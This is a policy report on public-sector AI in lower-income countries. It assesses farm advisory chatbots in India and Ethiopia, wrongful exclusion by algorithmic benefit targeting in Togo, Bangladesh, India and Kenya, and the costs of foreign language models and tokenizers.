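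India's Kisan e-Mitra, a chatbot that answers questions about a farm income-support scheme, had answered more than 9.3 million queries by December 2025 and was handling over 8,000 a day, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. It had handled about 14,500 a day in the first six months after an AI upgrade in February 2024, based on World Bank figures, so use may have fallen. Query counts measure use better than downloads do, but they can include repeat questions from farmers whose first answers didn't help.

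There seems to be no independent evaluation of MahaVISTAAR's accuracy or its effect on harvests. The World Bank, which supports the project, treats the downloads as proof that farmers are eager for reliable advice. The downloads are good evidence of this demand, but the reliability of MahaVISTAAR's advice still needs testing.

Evaluators have looked more closely at FarmerChat, a similar service from Digital Green. The research firm IDinsight found that 60 percent of users acted on its advice, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. Rural Voice's *Digital Green's AI Farming Assistant Crosses 10 Lakh Users* gives 67 percent of *active* users, so the result depends partly on who counts as a user. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (Collis, Kinyua and colleagues, 2026) reports a net promoter score of about 60 from a study of 800 farmers who used pilot services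 in Kenya and the Indian state of Bihar. This score is the percentage of users who would warmly recommend a service minus the percentage who are unenthusiastic. Neither measure shows whether the advice was correct, because people can follow and recommend wrong advice.

### Sarlaben, Ethiopia's service and Bhashini

Amul, a dairy co-operative in the Indian state of Gujarat, launched an AI assistant called Sarlaben in February 2026. Members can use it through an app or by calling on a basic phone or landline, according to AI News. The co-operative's 3.6 million farmers share 1,400 vets, about one for every 2,600 farmers, so quick advice about a sick cow could be valuable.

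The EkStep Foundation describes Sarlaben, Amul's AI assistant for dairy farmers, as "serving 3.6 million farmers", but Co-op News' *World’s largest dairy co-op Amul launches AI farm assistant* shows that this is the size of Amul's membership. On launch day, DeshGujarat's *Amul launches AI assistant ‘Sarlaben’ to support Gujarat dairy farmers* (2026) reported only that Amul expected to serve that many. The assistant's app had more than a million downloads by then, but the app existed before the assistant, so those downloads don't show demand for AI.

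Ethiopia's version is even harder to assess. The state news agency, ENA (2026), reported on 3 February that the country's Agricultural Transformation Institute had launched Ethiopia OpenAgriNet, a system for sharing farm data securely and with consent. The same day, Shega's *Ethiopia Turns to AI and Digital IDs to Rewire Agriculture Advisory Services* (2026) described the institute as still "working on" the network, which is meant to bring voice advice to more than 30 million farmers. Neither report gives user numbers. The institute may have launched the data system first, with the advice service to follow.

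Bhashini mostly works behind other services. It translates for MahaVISTAAR and hosts an open-source system for AI phone calls (EkStep Foundation's *The Open Infrastructure*). It has gathered about 13,000 hours of speech for training speech recognition and 475 hours for training artificial voices. These figures measure the data collected, not how accurately the platform works. A farmer needs it to correctly translate the name of a pest in her dialect, and an average accuracy score across all languages and topics could hide failures there. Because many services share Bhashini, a single correction or error can affect all of them.

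Official reach figures can be looser than any of these. NITI Aayog's *How Bharat-VISTAAR Is Connecting 140M+ Farmers to Smarter Agriculture* (2026) says a national farm advisory service is connecting more than 140 million farmers, but the government had issued only about 76 million digital farmer IDs by around the end of 2025, according to the Press Information Bureau. The larger figure more likely counts farmers the service is open to than farmers who have used it.

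### Did shared know-how cut set-up time?

Nilekani says the farm adviser took nine months to set up in Maharashtra, three months in Ethiopia and three weeks at Amul. The EkStep Foundation presents this as proof that sharing deployment experience cuts the time needed by over 90 percent. The drop from nine months to three weeks is about 92 percent, but all three durations come from the organisations promoting the approach.

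The nine-month figure for Maharashtra is also hard to reconcile with the dates in IIIT Bangalore's tender. The first phase of building began on 4 March 2025, and the state launched the app on 21 May, 11 weeks later. The nine months presumably include earlier planning, later improvements or both. If Ethiopia's three months cover only building, Ethiopia was no faster than Maharashtra.

Babu lists MahaVISTAAR, Amul's assistant, the national service and one in Bihar as products of the same design, so reusing software must have saved some time. A team that copies working code will launch sooner even if nobody has written down any lessons, and three cases are too few to separate the value of the code from the value of the advice.

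Amul also had an easier task. Maharashtra's government had to get 30 partner organisations to agree on data, responsibilities and checks. Amul is a single co-operative that already had the farmers' trust, an app and decades of records. It could launch in three weeks because it had done much of the slow institutional work long before anyone proposed a chatbot. A ministry that starts with paper records and rival departments is unlikely to launch as quickly. Governments also can't use any of these durations to estimate how long it will take for farmers to benefit.

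### The 100 diffusion pathways

In February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, twelve founders set a target of 100 "diffusion pathways" by 2030. The founders include EkStep, Anthropic, Google's foundation, the Gates Foundation, the United Nations Development Programme and the governments of Ethiopia, Italy and Kenya. A pathway consists of a playbook, which explains step by step how to deploy a service, and a toolkit of code, tests and safety checks that other organisations can reuse.

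Taking part requires no money. The EkStep Foundation mainly asks for knowledge and time, and it tells technology companies that joining will increase adoption of their tools. Anthropic, which sells AI models, therefore has a commercial reason as well as a charitable one to want the project to succeed.

In March 2026 EkStep cited three services, of which MahaVISTAAR was the most fully documented, and said that partners were documenting others. Reaching the coalition's target of 100 pathways by the end of 2030 would take about 20 a year. A pathway counts once it is complete enough for another organisation to start from, so the coalition could reach 100 without showing that any of the services had improved harvests or test scores. Requiring published figures on active use and at least one measured outcome for each pathway would make the target more meaningful.

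EkStep also says that technology is only about 30 percent of the work of reaching scale, and that the rest is data, languages, staff training, safeguards and organisational change. It attributes this to the Use Case Adoption Framework, which it says draws on hundreds of examples. The article by Kapoor and Lall that EkStep cites for the framework contains neither the percentage nor a method for calculating it. It is unclear whether the 30 percent is a share of money, staff time or items on a checklist.

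The framework is more useful as a checklist. A department using it has to specify who will use a tool, what problem it solves for them, and what it would take to turn a pilot into a national service. A proposal to "deploy a chatbot" would fail because it doesn't say who the users are. A proposal to help caseworkers clear a backlog would pass and give the department something to measure. Kapoor and Lall want governments to count use cases that work reliably in daily operation instead of counting pilots.

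### From eligible farmers to better-off ones

A service can reach many more people than it benefits. The table illustrates this with Maharashtra's farmers over one month. The middle column uses the estimates above for registered and active farmers, while the right-hand column assumes that the state meets its target for active use. The last three rows assume that 80 percent of active users get a correct answer to their most important question, 60 percent of those act on it (the lower FarmerChat figure), and half of those who act end up better off.

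| Stage | Estimated use | State's target for use |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 16,000,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Registered | 3,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Active | 220,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Correctly advised | 176,000 | 2,560,000 |
| Act on the advice | 105,600 | 1,536,000 |
| Better off | 52,800 | 768,000 |

Based on estimated use, about one in 57 registered farmers benefits. The share over a whole year would be higher because different farmers use the app in different months.

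Mistakes pass through the same stages. If 20 percent of active users get a wrong answer and 60 percent of them follow it, 26,400 farmers act on bad advice. Many of those errors would be harmless, but a wrong pesticide dose might not be. Doubling active use would double both the number of farmers who benefit and the number who act on bad advice. Raising accuracy from 80 to 95 percent would help only 9,900 more farmers but cut the number acting on bad advice from 26,400 to 6,600. A government that wants to expand a service quickly therefore has good reason to improve its accuracy first.

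### A large service with measured results

The eastern state of Odisha has shown that researchers can measure outcomes for a very large service. It launched a phone advice service for farmers, Ama Krushi, in 2018 and took full ownership in 2022, when about 3 million were using it. The service, now called Krushi Samruddhi, has more than 7 million users. A randomised evaluation in 2025 found that it improved farming practices, increased harvests and reduced severe crop losses, according to the World Bank. The benefits were 9 to 15 times the cost.

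That is an excellent return on public money, but the gain per farmer is too small to reduce rural poverty much. The service can cost as little as 15 cents per farmer a year, and at that cost the benefit would average $1.35 to $2.25. Odisha added AI only after the service was running, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from AI.

Generative AI might produce larger gains by answering individual questions, but it may also cost more. The World Bank expects it to make advice cheaper, but says only that a conversation costs "less than $1". If each answer cost 5 cents, answering four questions a year would cost 20 cents per farmer, more than the lowest estimate for Odisha's whole service.

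Comparisons without random assignment show much larger gains. Virtual Agronomist, an AI service in seven African countries, covered 200,000 plots in its first year, and its users' yields were 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it. Randomised and similar studies of simpler phone advice found average gains of about 4 percent. Advice tailored to a plot may well work better than a generic message but, as the Bank warns, the farmers who signed up were probably more skilled or better supplied than those who didn't.

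### AI inside government offices

Many public uses of AI involve no conversation with citizens. In Kenya, software helps assign court cases to mediators, who try to settle disputes without a trial. Suppose mediator A settles 60 percent of family disputes and 40 percent of commercial ones, while mediator B does the reverse. If each takes half of each type, they settle 50 percent of cases. If each takes only their stronger type, they settle 60 percent, with no extra staff. Real success rates are harder to judge, because a mediator who has settled four cases out of five may just have been lucky. The software also has to keep sending some cases to newcomers to estimate how good they are.

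Brazil's supreme court developed a tool called Victor to help with its enormous volume of paperwork. Victor reads scanned appeals, sorts the documents and matches appeals to legal questions the court has already taken up. Litigants benefit only if the time saved leads to faster decisions, which also depends on having enough judges and clerks for the next stage.

The World Bank's *AI Procurement Contracts* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to classify 6.1 million public contracts and found 17,865 that involved AI, about three in every thousand. These contracts are the basis for the Bank's finding that governments in lower-income countries rely mainly on predictive AI. Common purposes were supporting decisions, analysing maps and satellite images, and warning of disasters. Tools that deal with the public were concentrated in the environment, transport and agriculture.

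The finding that predictive AI dominates is more reliable than the exact count of AI contracts, because errors would have to fall very unevenly across types of AI to overturn it. If GPT-5 had mislabelled one ordinary contract in a thousand as AI, it would have added about 6,100 false entries, a third of the total. Contracts also leave out free chatbots and tools that civil servants build themselves, and a signed contract doesn't prove that anyone used the product.

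### Why pilots stall

A pilot can start with a grant and a few enthusiasts, but a permanent service needs a budget, a contract and someone accountable for its mistakes. Trevor Mundel, who leads global health at the Gates Foundation, told the Delhi panel that well-meaning funders had started thousands of small pilots. Separate groups approach the ministries of health, education and agriculture, and each tries to build its own digital infrastructure. The Gates Foundation now supports "scaling hubs" in Rwanda, Nigeria and Senegal, with Kenya to follow, which give governments money to expand promising pilots. This should reduce duplication, although a hub that picks a weak product could spread it across a whole country.

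Procurement rules are another obstacle. Esther Dweck, Brazil's minister of management and innovation, told the same panel that civil servants choose the cheapest, least risky option because they fear auditors. That makes it hard to buy an experimental tool, because a department may not know exactly what it needs until it has worked with a supplier. Dweck's ministry is trying to judge purchases by their results and to accept that some will fail. Governments could protect both officials and taxpayers by paying for a small test first, with a published standard the tool must meet before the larger contract begins.

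Staff can also gradually stop using a tool without rejecting it. Irina Ghose, who runs Anthropic's Indian business, told the panel that AI projects rarely fail suddenly; people use them less and less. Teachers' use of TheTeacher.AI in Sierra Leone faded like this. A department that reports only cumulative registrations would miss such a decline, because that total cannot fall.

Upkeep takes more work than many buyers expect. Pest guidance, market feeds and scheme rules all change, and Collis and colleagues found that keeping the approved sources current was laborious. Running costs also rise with use, because every question uses computing power. A fixed grant that comfortably covers 10,000 users may run out in weeks if a million people use the service.

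The terms of donor funding therefore matter. The Gates Foundation has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Horizon1000, its programme with OpenAI announced in January 2026, offers $50 million in money, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African primary-care clinics by 2028, starting in Rwanda. That averages $50,000 per clinic, enough to pay for equipment and training as well as software. But a company that donates its technology gains experience and potential customers, and a clinic may find it hard to switch once staff depend on one product. Before a pilot starts, the health ministry should know what the service would cost each year at full scale, who will pay when the grant ends, and whether another model could replace the donated one.

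One workable arrangement is a build-operate-transfer agreement, in which an outside organisation builds and runs a service and then hands it over to the government. Odisha's advice service began this way, and the number of farmers it served more than doubled after the handover.

### Building evaluation into a rollout

Answer quality is the easiest thing to check. Each month agronomists could mark a random sample of 1,000 real questions and answers without knowing which version of the software produced each answer. If 80 percent were correct, the margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. They should also listen to the original recordings, because they can't tell from a transcript whether the software misheard the question. Digital Green's staff have already tested speech recognition on data from their own service, in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages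 in Agricultural Contexts* (2026).

Measuring benefits is harder once a service is open to everyone, because no group is left without access. Researchers can instead choose at random whom to encourage to use it. Suppose field staff demonstrate the MahaVISTAAR app in 500 villages chosen by lottery, and 22 percent of farmers there become active users, compared with 2 percent elsewhere. If harvests in the 500 villages are 1 percent larger on average, the gain per additional user is about 5 percent (1 ÷ 0.20). This calculation assumes that the demonstration helps only by getting people to use the app, so field staff must not also give farming advice.

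Amul could run such a test especially cheaply because it already records how much milk its members sell to it, in about 2 billion transactions a year. It could introduce Sarlaben through demonstrations in some of its 18,500 villages before others, in random order, and compare milk deliveries without a survey. The comparison would leave out milk that families drink or sell elsewhere, but Amul could survey a small sample of villages to check whether those amounts had changed.

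## When public AI systems wrongly exclude or misjudge people

A family can't ignore a decision to cancel its ration card the way a farmer can ignore a chatbot's advice. Governments use predictive AI to help decide who gets food, cash and cheap health insurance, partly because they don't know what most people earn. In Kenya, 83 percent of workers are in informal jobs with no reliable income records, according to The Elephant's *Hiding Behind AI* (2026).

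### How a model estimates poverty

The traditional method, the proxy means test, dates from the 1990s. Interviewers record in detail what a sample of households consumes, along with things that are easier to check, such as the roof, the toilet and whether there is a radio. A model then estimates how much each item raises or lowers predicted consumption, so officials need to check only those items for everyone else. A simple model might start at $60 per person a month, add $15 for a tiled roof and subtract $5 for each child. It would predict $55 per person for a family with a tiled roof and four children.

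Phone scoring replaces the list of possessions with phone records. The phone company's data show how often someone tops up her credit, how many people she calls and which masts her phone connects to, but not what she says on calls. Researchers match these records to a consumption survey and train a machine learning model to find patterns that distinguish poorer users from richer ones. The model can then score millions of people whom nobody has interviewed.

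Satellite images are better suited to estimating the wealth of places than of individuals. Software that uses merged databases instead checks for facts that disqualify a family, such as owning a car. It has to determine whether similar names in two registers belong to the same person.

All these methods make two kinds of mistake. An exclusion error denies support to someone entitled to it, and an inclusion error gives support to someone who isn't. Even a low error rate can affect many people. If 50 million people are entitled to a benefit, an exclusion error rate of 2 percent leaves out one million.

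When a programme has a fixed number of places, each exclusion error also creates an inclusion error. Suppose 21 of 100 households are poor and the programme has money for 21 places. If officials find 11 of the poor households, the other 10 miss out and 10 better-off households take their places. The exclusion error is 48 percent (10 ÷ 21).

### Emergency payments in Togo

In April 2020, Togo launched Novissi, a programme of emergency payments by mobile money. The programme first paid informal workers around the capital, Lomé. When the government wanted to extend it to poor rural areas, officials had no register of household incomes and no time to build one during the pandemic. They used poverty estimates based on satellite images to choose the 100 poorest cantons (the country's smallest administrative areas), then used phone records to identify the poorest 29 percent of phone users there,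 which was as many as the programme could afford to pay.

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, evaluated the method, which they had helped design. They estimated that it missed 53 percent of the poorest 29 percent, while the feasible alternatives would have missed 59 to 78 percent. Choosing people at random would have missed 70 percent. Phone scoring was therefore the best option available, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. (The World Bank reports that it cut exclusion errors by 421 percent compared with geographic targeting, a misprint for 4 to 21 percent.)

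The researchers couldn't measure consumption by phone, so they used a proxy means test as their measure of who was poor. In a simulated national programme based on an earlier survey that did measure consumption, phone scoring missed 50 percent of the poor, compared with 37 percent for a proxy means test. Togo could not have used the proxy means test in 2020 because it did not have the data it required for every household.

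Many people also missed out because they didn't try to sign up or tried and failed. About 40 percent of registered voters in the eligible areas tried to sign up, and 72 percent of those who tried succeeded. If poor people tried and succeeded at the same rates, and the model correctly identified 47 percent of them, only about 14 of every 100 poor voters would have been paid (0.40 × 0.72 × 0.47).

Aiken and colleagues found no sign that the model wrongly excluded women more often than men. But in rural areas only 33 percent of women owned a phone, compared with 71 percent of men. Requiring a phone can therefore keep many women from applying, even if the model passes a fairness test.

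### A different result in Bangladesh

In 2023 the government of Bangladesh and the charity GiveDirectly gave about $300 each to 22,000 households in three subdistricts of Cox's Bazar. The programme aimed to reach the poorest 21 percent. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of finding them. A proxy means test identified 52 percent of the poor households, and scoring households from phone data identified 32 percent. Meetings at which 12 to 25 residents ranked their neighbours identified 26 percent, only slightly better than the 21 percent expected from a lottery.

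The results in Bangladesh and Togo differed partly because phone scoring was compared with different alternatives. Interviewers in Bangladesh could visit homes, so the alternative was a good asset survey, whereas in Togo it was mainly rough guesses based on where people lived or what work they did.

Phone use also tracked poverty less closely in Bangladesh than in rural Togo. The correlation between people's phone-based rank and their poverty rank was 0.23 in Bangladesh and 0.38 in rural Togo (0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match).

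The spread of incomes matters too. Across a whole country, knowing that someone lives in a poor region is quite useful for estimating how poor they are. It is much less useful within Togo's 100 poorest cantons, so phone records added more information there. But if most people have similar incomes, even small errors in their scores can put many of them on the wrong side of the cut-off.

Less accurate scoring can still do more good if it is much cheaper. Suppose a government is screening one million households, and an asset survey costs $4 per household while phone scoring costs 50 cents. The table combines these hypothetical costs with the accuracy figures from Bangladesh.

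| | Asset survey | Phone scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of screening | $4 million | $0.5 million |
| Money that reaches the poor from a $5 million budget | $0.5 million | $1.4 million |
| Money that reaches the poor from a $50 million budget | $23.9 million | $15.8 million |

With these figures, phone scoring is better for budgets below $9.6 million. Aiken and colleagues estimate that it would be the best choice for up to 30 percent of countries' social assistance programmes. The World Bank is more cautious and says accuracy has to improve first. It also notes that only 45 percent of the Bangladeshi households thought phone scoring was fair.

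The phone method can also be the better choice when a government needs to pay people within weeks. But the model needs recent data. In Togo, using a model or phone records about 18 months old erased nearly all the accuracy that phone scoring had gained over geographic targeting.

### Cancelled ration cards in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika, which combines up to 30 databases to check whether families qualify for benefits. It wrongly matched Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali, according to the Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), an investigation with Al Jazeera. Car owners can't get subsidised food, so officials refused his family a ration card. His wife, Bismillah Bee, found the car's real owner with a charity's help. Officials admitted the mistake but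 then claimed, wrongly, that the family earned too much.

Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million ration cards between 2014 and 2019. The system can't have caused all of these cancellations, because the state only began using it for food rations in 2016. Petitioners told the courts that families had received no notice and learned of the cancellations when shops refused to serve them, according to The Caravan's *Cancelled ration cards deprived Telangana’s poor of food rations amid lockdown*.

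In April 2022, India's Supreme Court ordered officials to make field visits to check the ration cards cancelled in Telangana. The judges said the state should have been more cautious, according to The News Minute's *Should be cautious SC pulls Telangana over 19 lakh cancelled ration cards*. By July, officials had processed 205,734 review applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent.

That percentage does not show how often the original cancellations were wrong, because most families who lost a card had not applied for a review. Some may never have heard about it, and those who did apply may have had stronger cases than the rest. But the reviews show that wrongful exclusion went well beyond the few families whom journalists visited.

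The state's information technology secretary, Jayesh Ranjan, replied that the old system of home visits had depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption, and that Samagra Vedika was transparent. But his department refused to release the source code, saying the developer had rights over it. The government had earlier said that the system linked a car or house to the wrong person in less than 5 percent of cases and that most of those errors had been corrected. In January 2024 the state was using the same technology to issue new cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024).

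Haryana has had the same problem as Telangana. The Reporters' Collective found that a family database there wrongly listed thousands of people as dead, which stopped their pensions.

### Face matching for food rations

Since July 2025, India has required face matching for the rations that childcare centres give to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. A worker photographs the woman with a phone, and software compares the picture with the one in her Aadhaar record. The government says this prevents duplicate and fictitious claims.

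*AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand whose face no longer matched a photograph taken when she was 18. She also couldn't receive the one-time password because her husband had taken the phone to Delhi, where he worked. The centre removed her name and her rations stopped. At a centre in Bihar, three pregnant women and five nursing mothers lost their places after failed matches.

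By June 2026, 97.87 percent of the 43.7 million eligible people had completed verification, according to South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026). State completion rates ranged from 75 percent in Arunachal Pradesh to 99.94 percent in Karnataka. The 932,322 people who had not completed verification may still have received food, but the ministry gave no figure when members of parliament asked how many people had received their rations late or not at all.

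The national rate may also understate the problem. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors had instructed them to remove women who repeatedly failed and add others who could pass. If 90 of 100 women pass and a worker deletes the other 10, the completion rate rises to 100 percent even though no additional women receive food.

The ministry says that face matching works offline, that it is needed only once, and that a woman who can't come to a centre can nominate someone to collect her food. A February 2026 update also lets pregnant women and new mothers use other identity documents if a supervisor approves. This should help women whose photographs are out of date, though they still have to persuade the supervisor. The ministry has not said whether it tested the system's accuracy on pregnant women before making it compulsory.

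### Health insurance premiums in Kenya

Kenya's Social Health Authority charges informal workers 2.75 percent of their household income for health insurance, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. The authority estimates that income from 43 facts about the household. Lighthouse Reports and its partners rebuilt the model using the same 2021 household survey the authority had trained it on. The authority released the formula and the list of variables only after they complained to Kenya's Ombudsman.

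Their reconstruction overestimated consumption for 80 percent of the poorest households and underestimated it for more than 60 percent of the richest. It misclassified 39 percent of households in the poorest two-fifths as better off. The real system may differ, because the authority did not release the weight its model gives each fact.

This pattern is a known weakness of the method, which pulls its estimates towards the average. Suppose households with a certain kind of roof, toilet and radio earn 20,000 shillings a month on average. The model would charge all of them 550 shillings, although a family that earns 12,000 should pay 330 and one that earns 28,000 should pay 770.

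The government had warnings before the launch in October 2024. The consultancy IDinsight reported that the model was "inequitable, particularly for low-income households". David Khaoya, a health economist who worked on the early design, told reporters that officials had chosen to classify rich households accurately at the expense of poor ones. He reasoned that a rich person who pays too little will never complain, while a poor person who pays too much can appeal.

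An appeal is little help in an emergency. The Elephant describes Peris Nduta, who washes clothes for a living and learned what her premium was when she needed surgery on a broken leg. She had to pay 7,800 shillings in advance for a full year, and her friends raised less than half of it. The hospital sent her home and operated a week later.

More than 20 million people have registered for the insurance, but only about 5 million pay regularly. Incorrect premiums are probably only one reason, since some families could not afford even the correct amount.

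The authority did not answer the reporters' detailed questions before publication. It later called proxy means testing a globally recognised best practice (People Daily, *SHA defends AI means testing system after expose*) and maintained that the tool protects low-income households (Nyambura, 2026, *SHA defends means-testing tool amid scrutiny over healthcare premiums*). It pointed out that under the old scheme an informal worker earning 10,000 shillings a month paid 500, or 5 percent of her income, while someone earning a million paid 0.17 percent.

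That is a good argument for charging a percentage of income, but it doesn't address the criticism of how the authority estimates income. If the model correctly estimates the income of the worker who earns 10,000 shillings, she now pays 300. If it estimates 23,600, she pays about 650, which is more than before.

### Surveillance and data protection

A government that scores people needs a lot of data about them. Call records can reveal where someone sleeps and whom they contact, even without the content of the calls. Samagra Vedika began as a police tool for profiling people of interest and now holds data on more than 30 million residents. Information people give to one office for one purpose can therefore affect their dealings with many others.

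In the Bangladesh study, researchers limited the risk by asking households for consent and having phone company staff calculate the statistics, so the researchers never saw the raw call records. They also removed names and numbers before analysing the data. Consent is harder to obtain when a government scores everyone with a phone, and a hungry family may not feel free to refuse.

Workers in Jharkhand told Rizwan that women had to keep coming for face scans during two months when the centres had no food, or the system would remove them. In those months the scans burdened the women without even controlling who got rations.

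### Mistakes by human officials

Human selection can be just as inaccurate. The neighbours in Bangladesh did worse than the phone model at finding households with low consumption, although they were more likely to choose widows and may have had a broader idea of need. Aiken and colleagues cite a 2004 review that found that a quarter of programmes for the poor in low-income countries gave more to richer households than to poorer ones. Maritim, Mbau and colleagues report in *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* that Kenya's earlier scheme, in which counties chose poor families for free health cover, also wrongly excluded some poor families and led to mistrust.

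Replacing a biased or corrupt official with a model can therefore be an improvement. But a faulty model repeats the same mistake across a whole state or country, while one official's mistakes usually affect one area. The model's errors can also be harder to challenge. SQ Masood, the activist who took Telangana to court, said people could once get an explanation from local officials, but now the officials don't know the reason either.

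Rich countries have had similar failures. Between 2015 and 2019, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people, and the government resigned over it in 2021. The World Bank warns that where institutions are weaker, officials may take longer to find mistakes and citizens may have fewer ways to contest them. The Bank doesn't measure this effect, but Telangana's court-ordered review came six years after the state began using Samagra Vedika for rations.

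### Which safeguards work

Human review works best when the reviewer collects new evidence. Telangana's officials were always allowed to overrule the software, but they often accepted its result even when families showed that it was wrong. The court-ordered checks restored thousands of cards. An official would have learned more by visiting Bismillah Bee's home, where 13 people shared three rooms, than by checking the database again.

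The evidence for notice and appeal is weaker. Telangana shows the harm of giving no notice, but none of these cases shows how many mistakes a warning letter would prevent. Kenya relied on appeals to correct its model, yet there seem to be no published figures on how many people appeal or succeed. It would be safer to keep paying a benefit, or charge only the minimum premium, until someone has decided the appeal, though this would cost more when the original decision was right.

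Audits are good at finding errors, but someone has to act on the findings. IDinsight found the problem in Kenya before the launch, and the government went ahead anyway. Corrections also need testing. When Lighthouse Reports tested the consultancy's proposed changes, the share of low-income households in the correct payment band fell from 54 to 47 percent.

The best-supported safeguard is probably another way for people to get their benefits when the technology fails. Andhra Pradesh's smartcard programme had such a fallback, and Jharkhand's stricter fingerprint rules did more harm. But the two states also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the fallback was the reason.

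### How common the harm is

Case reports show that these systems have wrongly excluded people, but not how often. Journalists look for people who have suffered, and many other victims may never come forward. Official totals don't separate wrongful cancellations from justified ones. India deleted 4.14 million "ineligible" ration cards in 2025, according to ETV Bharat (2026). If even 1 percent of those families were eligible, 41,400 families wrongly lost their cards.

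Secrecy makes the true rate of wrongful cancellations harder to find, as Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) argues. But a government could estimate it without publishing any code by choosing 2,000 cancelled cards at random and sending independent inspectors to the families. If 7.5 percent of the cancellations in the sample were wrong, the margin of error would be only about 1.2 percentage points.

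## Prices, access and dependence on foreign models

The main strategic objection to the applied AI strategy is that a country using AI without building it lets others decide what the AI costs, who may use it and how it behaves. For a simple service such as farming advice, cost is now the smallest of these worries, although prices can change sharply within weeks.

### The yearly bill for 50 million people

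AI companies charge by the token, with a higher price for text the model writes (output) than for text it reads (input). Suppose 50 million people each ask a public voice service two questions a month, or 1.2 billion questions a year in total. For each question, the model reads 3,000 tokens, mostly instructions and approved guidance, and writes a 300-token reply.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the company's most capable generally available model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, each question would cost 2.4 cents for 3,000 input tokens and 1.2 cents for a 300-token answer. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI charges the same for its top model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and a quarter as much for the mid-priced GPT-6.2 Sol.

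The cheap open-weight model in the table is V4.1-Flash, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its off-peak prices come from *DeepSeek releases DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Doets, 2026), and peak prices are double.

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost per question | Yearly bill | Yearly cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | $8 / $40 | 3.6 cents | $43.2 million | 86 cents |
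| GPT-6.2 Sol (closed) | $2 / $10 | 0.9 cents | $10.8 million | 22 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, peak (open-weight) | $0.30 / $1.20 | 0.13 cents | $1.5 million | 3 cents |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, off-peak (open-weight) | $0.15 / $0.60 | 0.06 cents | $0.8 million | 2 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna (closed) | $0.10 / $0.50 | 0.05 cents | $0.5 million | 1 cent |

The leading closed model costs 29 times as much as DeepSeek's open-weight model at peak rates. But the cheapest model in the table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, is also closed, so a government that looked only at price might choose to depend on an American company.

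Only Fable 5.2 clearly misses Nilekani's target of one rupee per transaction, but that target has to cover other costs besides the language model. If each call lasts two minutes and the phone company charges a hypothetical one cent a minute, calls would cost $24 million a year, 16 times what DeepSeek would cost at its peak rates. Transcribing the question and reading out the answer would cost extra. A ministry using a cheap model may save more by negotiating with phone companies than by changing models.

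The price also depends on the time of day. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* listed the peak hours in early September as 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC on weekdays. In India, those hours are 6:30 to 9:30 a.m. and 11:30 a.m. to 3:30 p.m., when many farmers would call.

The bill also depends on how developers set up the service. If 2,000 of the 3,000 input tokens are identical instructions that Anthropic can store and reuse at its lower rate of $0.20 per million, the Fable bill falls to about $24 million. If the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the original bill rises to about $91 million. If the service could reliably identify the hardest 5 percent of questions, it could send those to Fable and the rest to DeepSeek at peak rates, for a total of about $3.6 million.

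### Languages that need more tokens

The same sentence can cost more to process in Telugu than in English when a provider charges by the token. Tokens are the pieces that a program called a tokenizer splits text into before a model processes it. Developers build the tokenizer's vocabulary from a large sample of writing, and frequent sequences of letters get their own tokens. A common English word may therefore be one token, while a common word in a language that is rare in the sample may be split into many, some smaller than a single letter.

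When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it published the number of tokens that its old and new tokenizers needed for one short greeting:

| Language | Older tokenizer (GPT-4) | Newer tokenizer (GPT-4o) | Newer tokenizer, relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 1.9 |

One greeting is a tiny sample, but if its token ratios to English held across the voice service and all the text were in Telugu, a $43 million bill would rise to $81 million with the newer tokenizer and $254 million with the older one. A wider 2023 comparison by Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues, *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages*, found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another.

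Extra tokens also make replies slower, which is annoying on a phone call. Developers can limit the cost by keeping the instructions and guidance in English and translating only the question and answer, but a mistranslated pest or drug name could then make an otherwise correct reply wrong. OpenAI's new tokenizer cut the cost of processing Gujarati by three-quarters, without any action by an Indian ministry. Speakers of smaller languages still have to wait for a developer to decide that improving support for their language is worth the effort.

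### Prices that rise as well as fall

The long fall in prices has been uneven. In August 2026 DeepSeek raised the peak price of output from its V4-Flash model from $0.28 to $1.32 per million tokens, with three days' notice, according to Fortune (2026). The voice service's annual bill for output alone would have risen from about $100,000 to $475,000. Less than a month later DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash and cut prices by up to 32 percent, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*. Even after the cut, output at peak times cost more than four times as much as in July.

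American prices also fell over the same months. OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by about 80 percent in July. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) links the pressure on American companies partly to cheap Chinese open-weight models. Competition between the two countries has therefore helped buyers who don't use either country's most expensive products.

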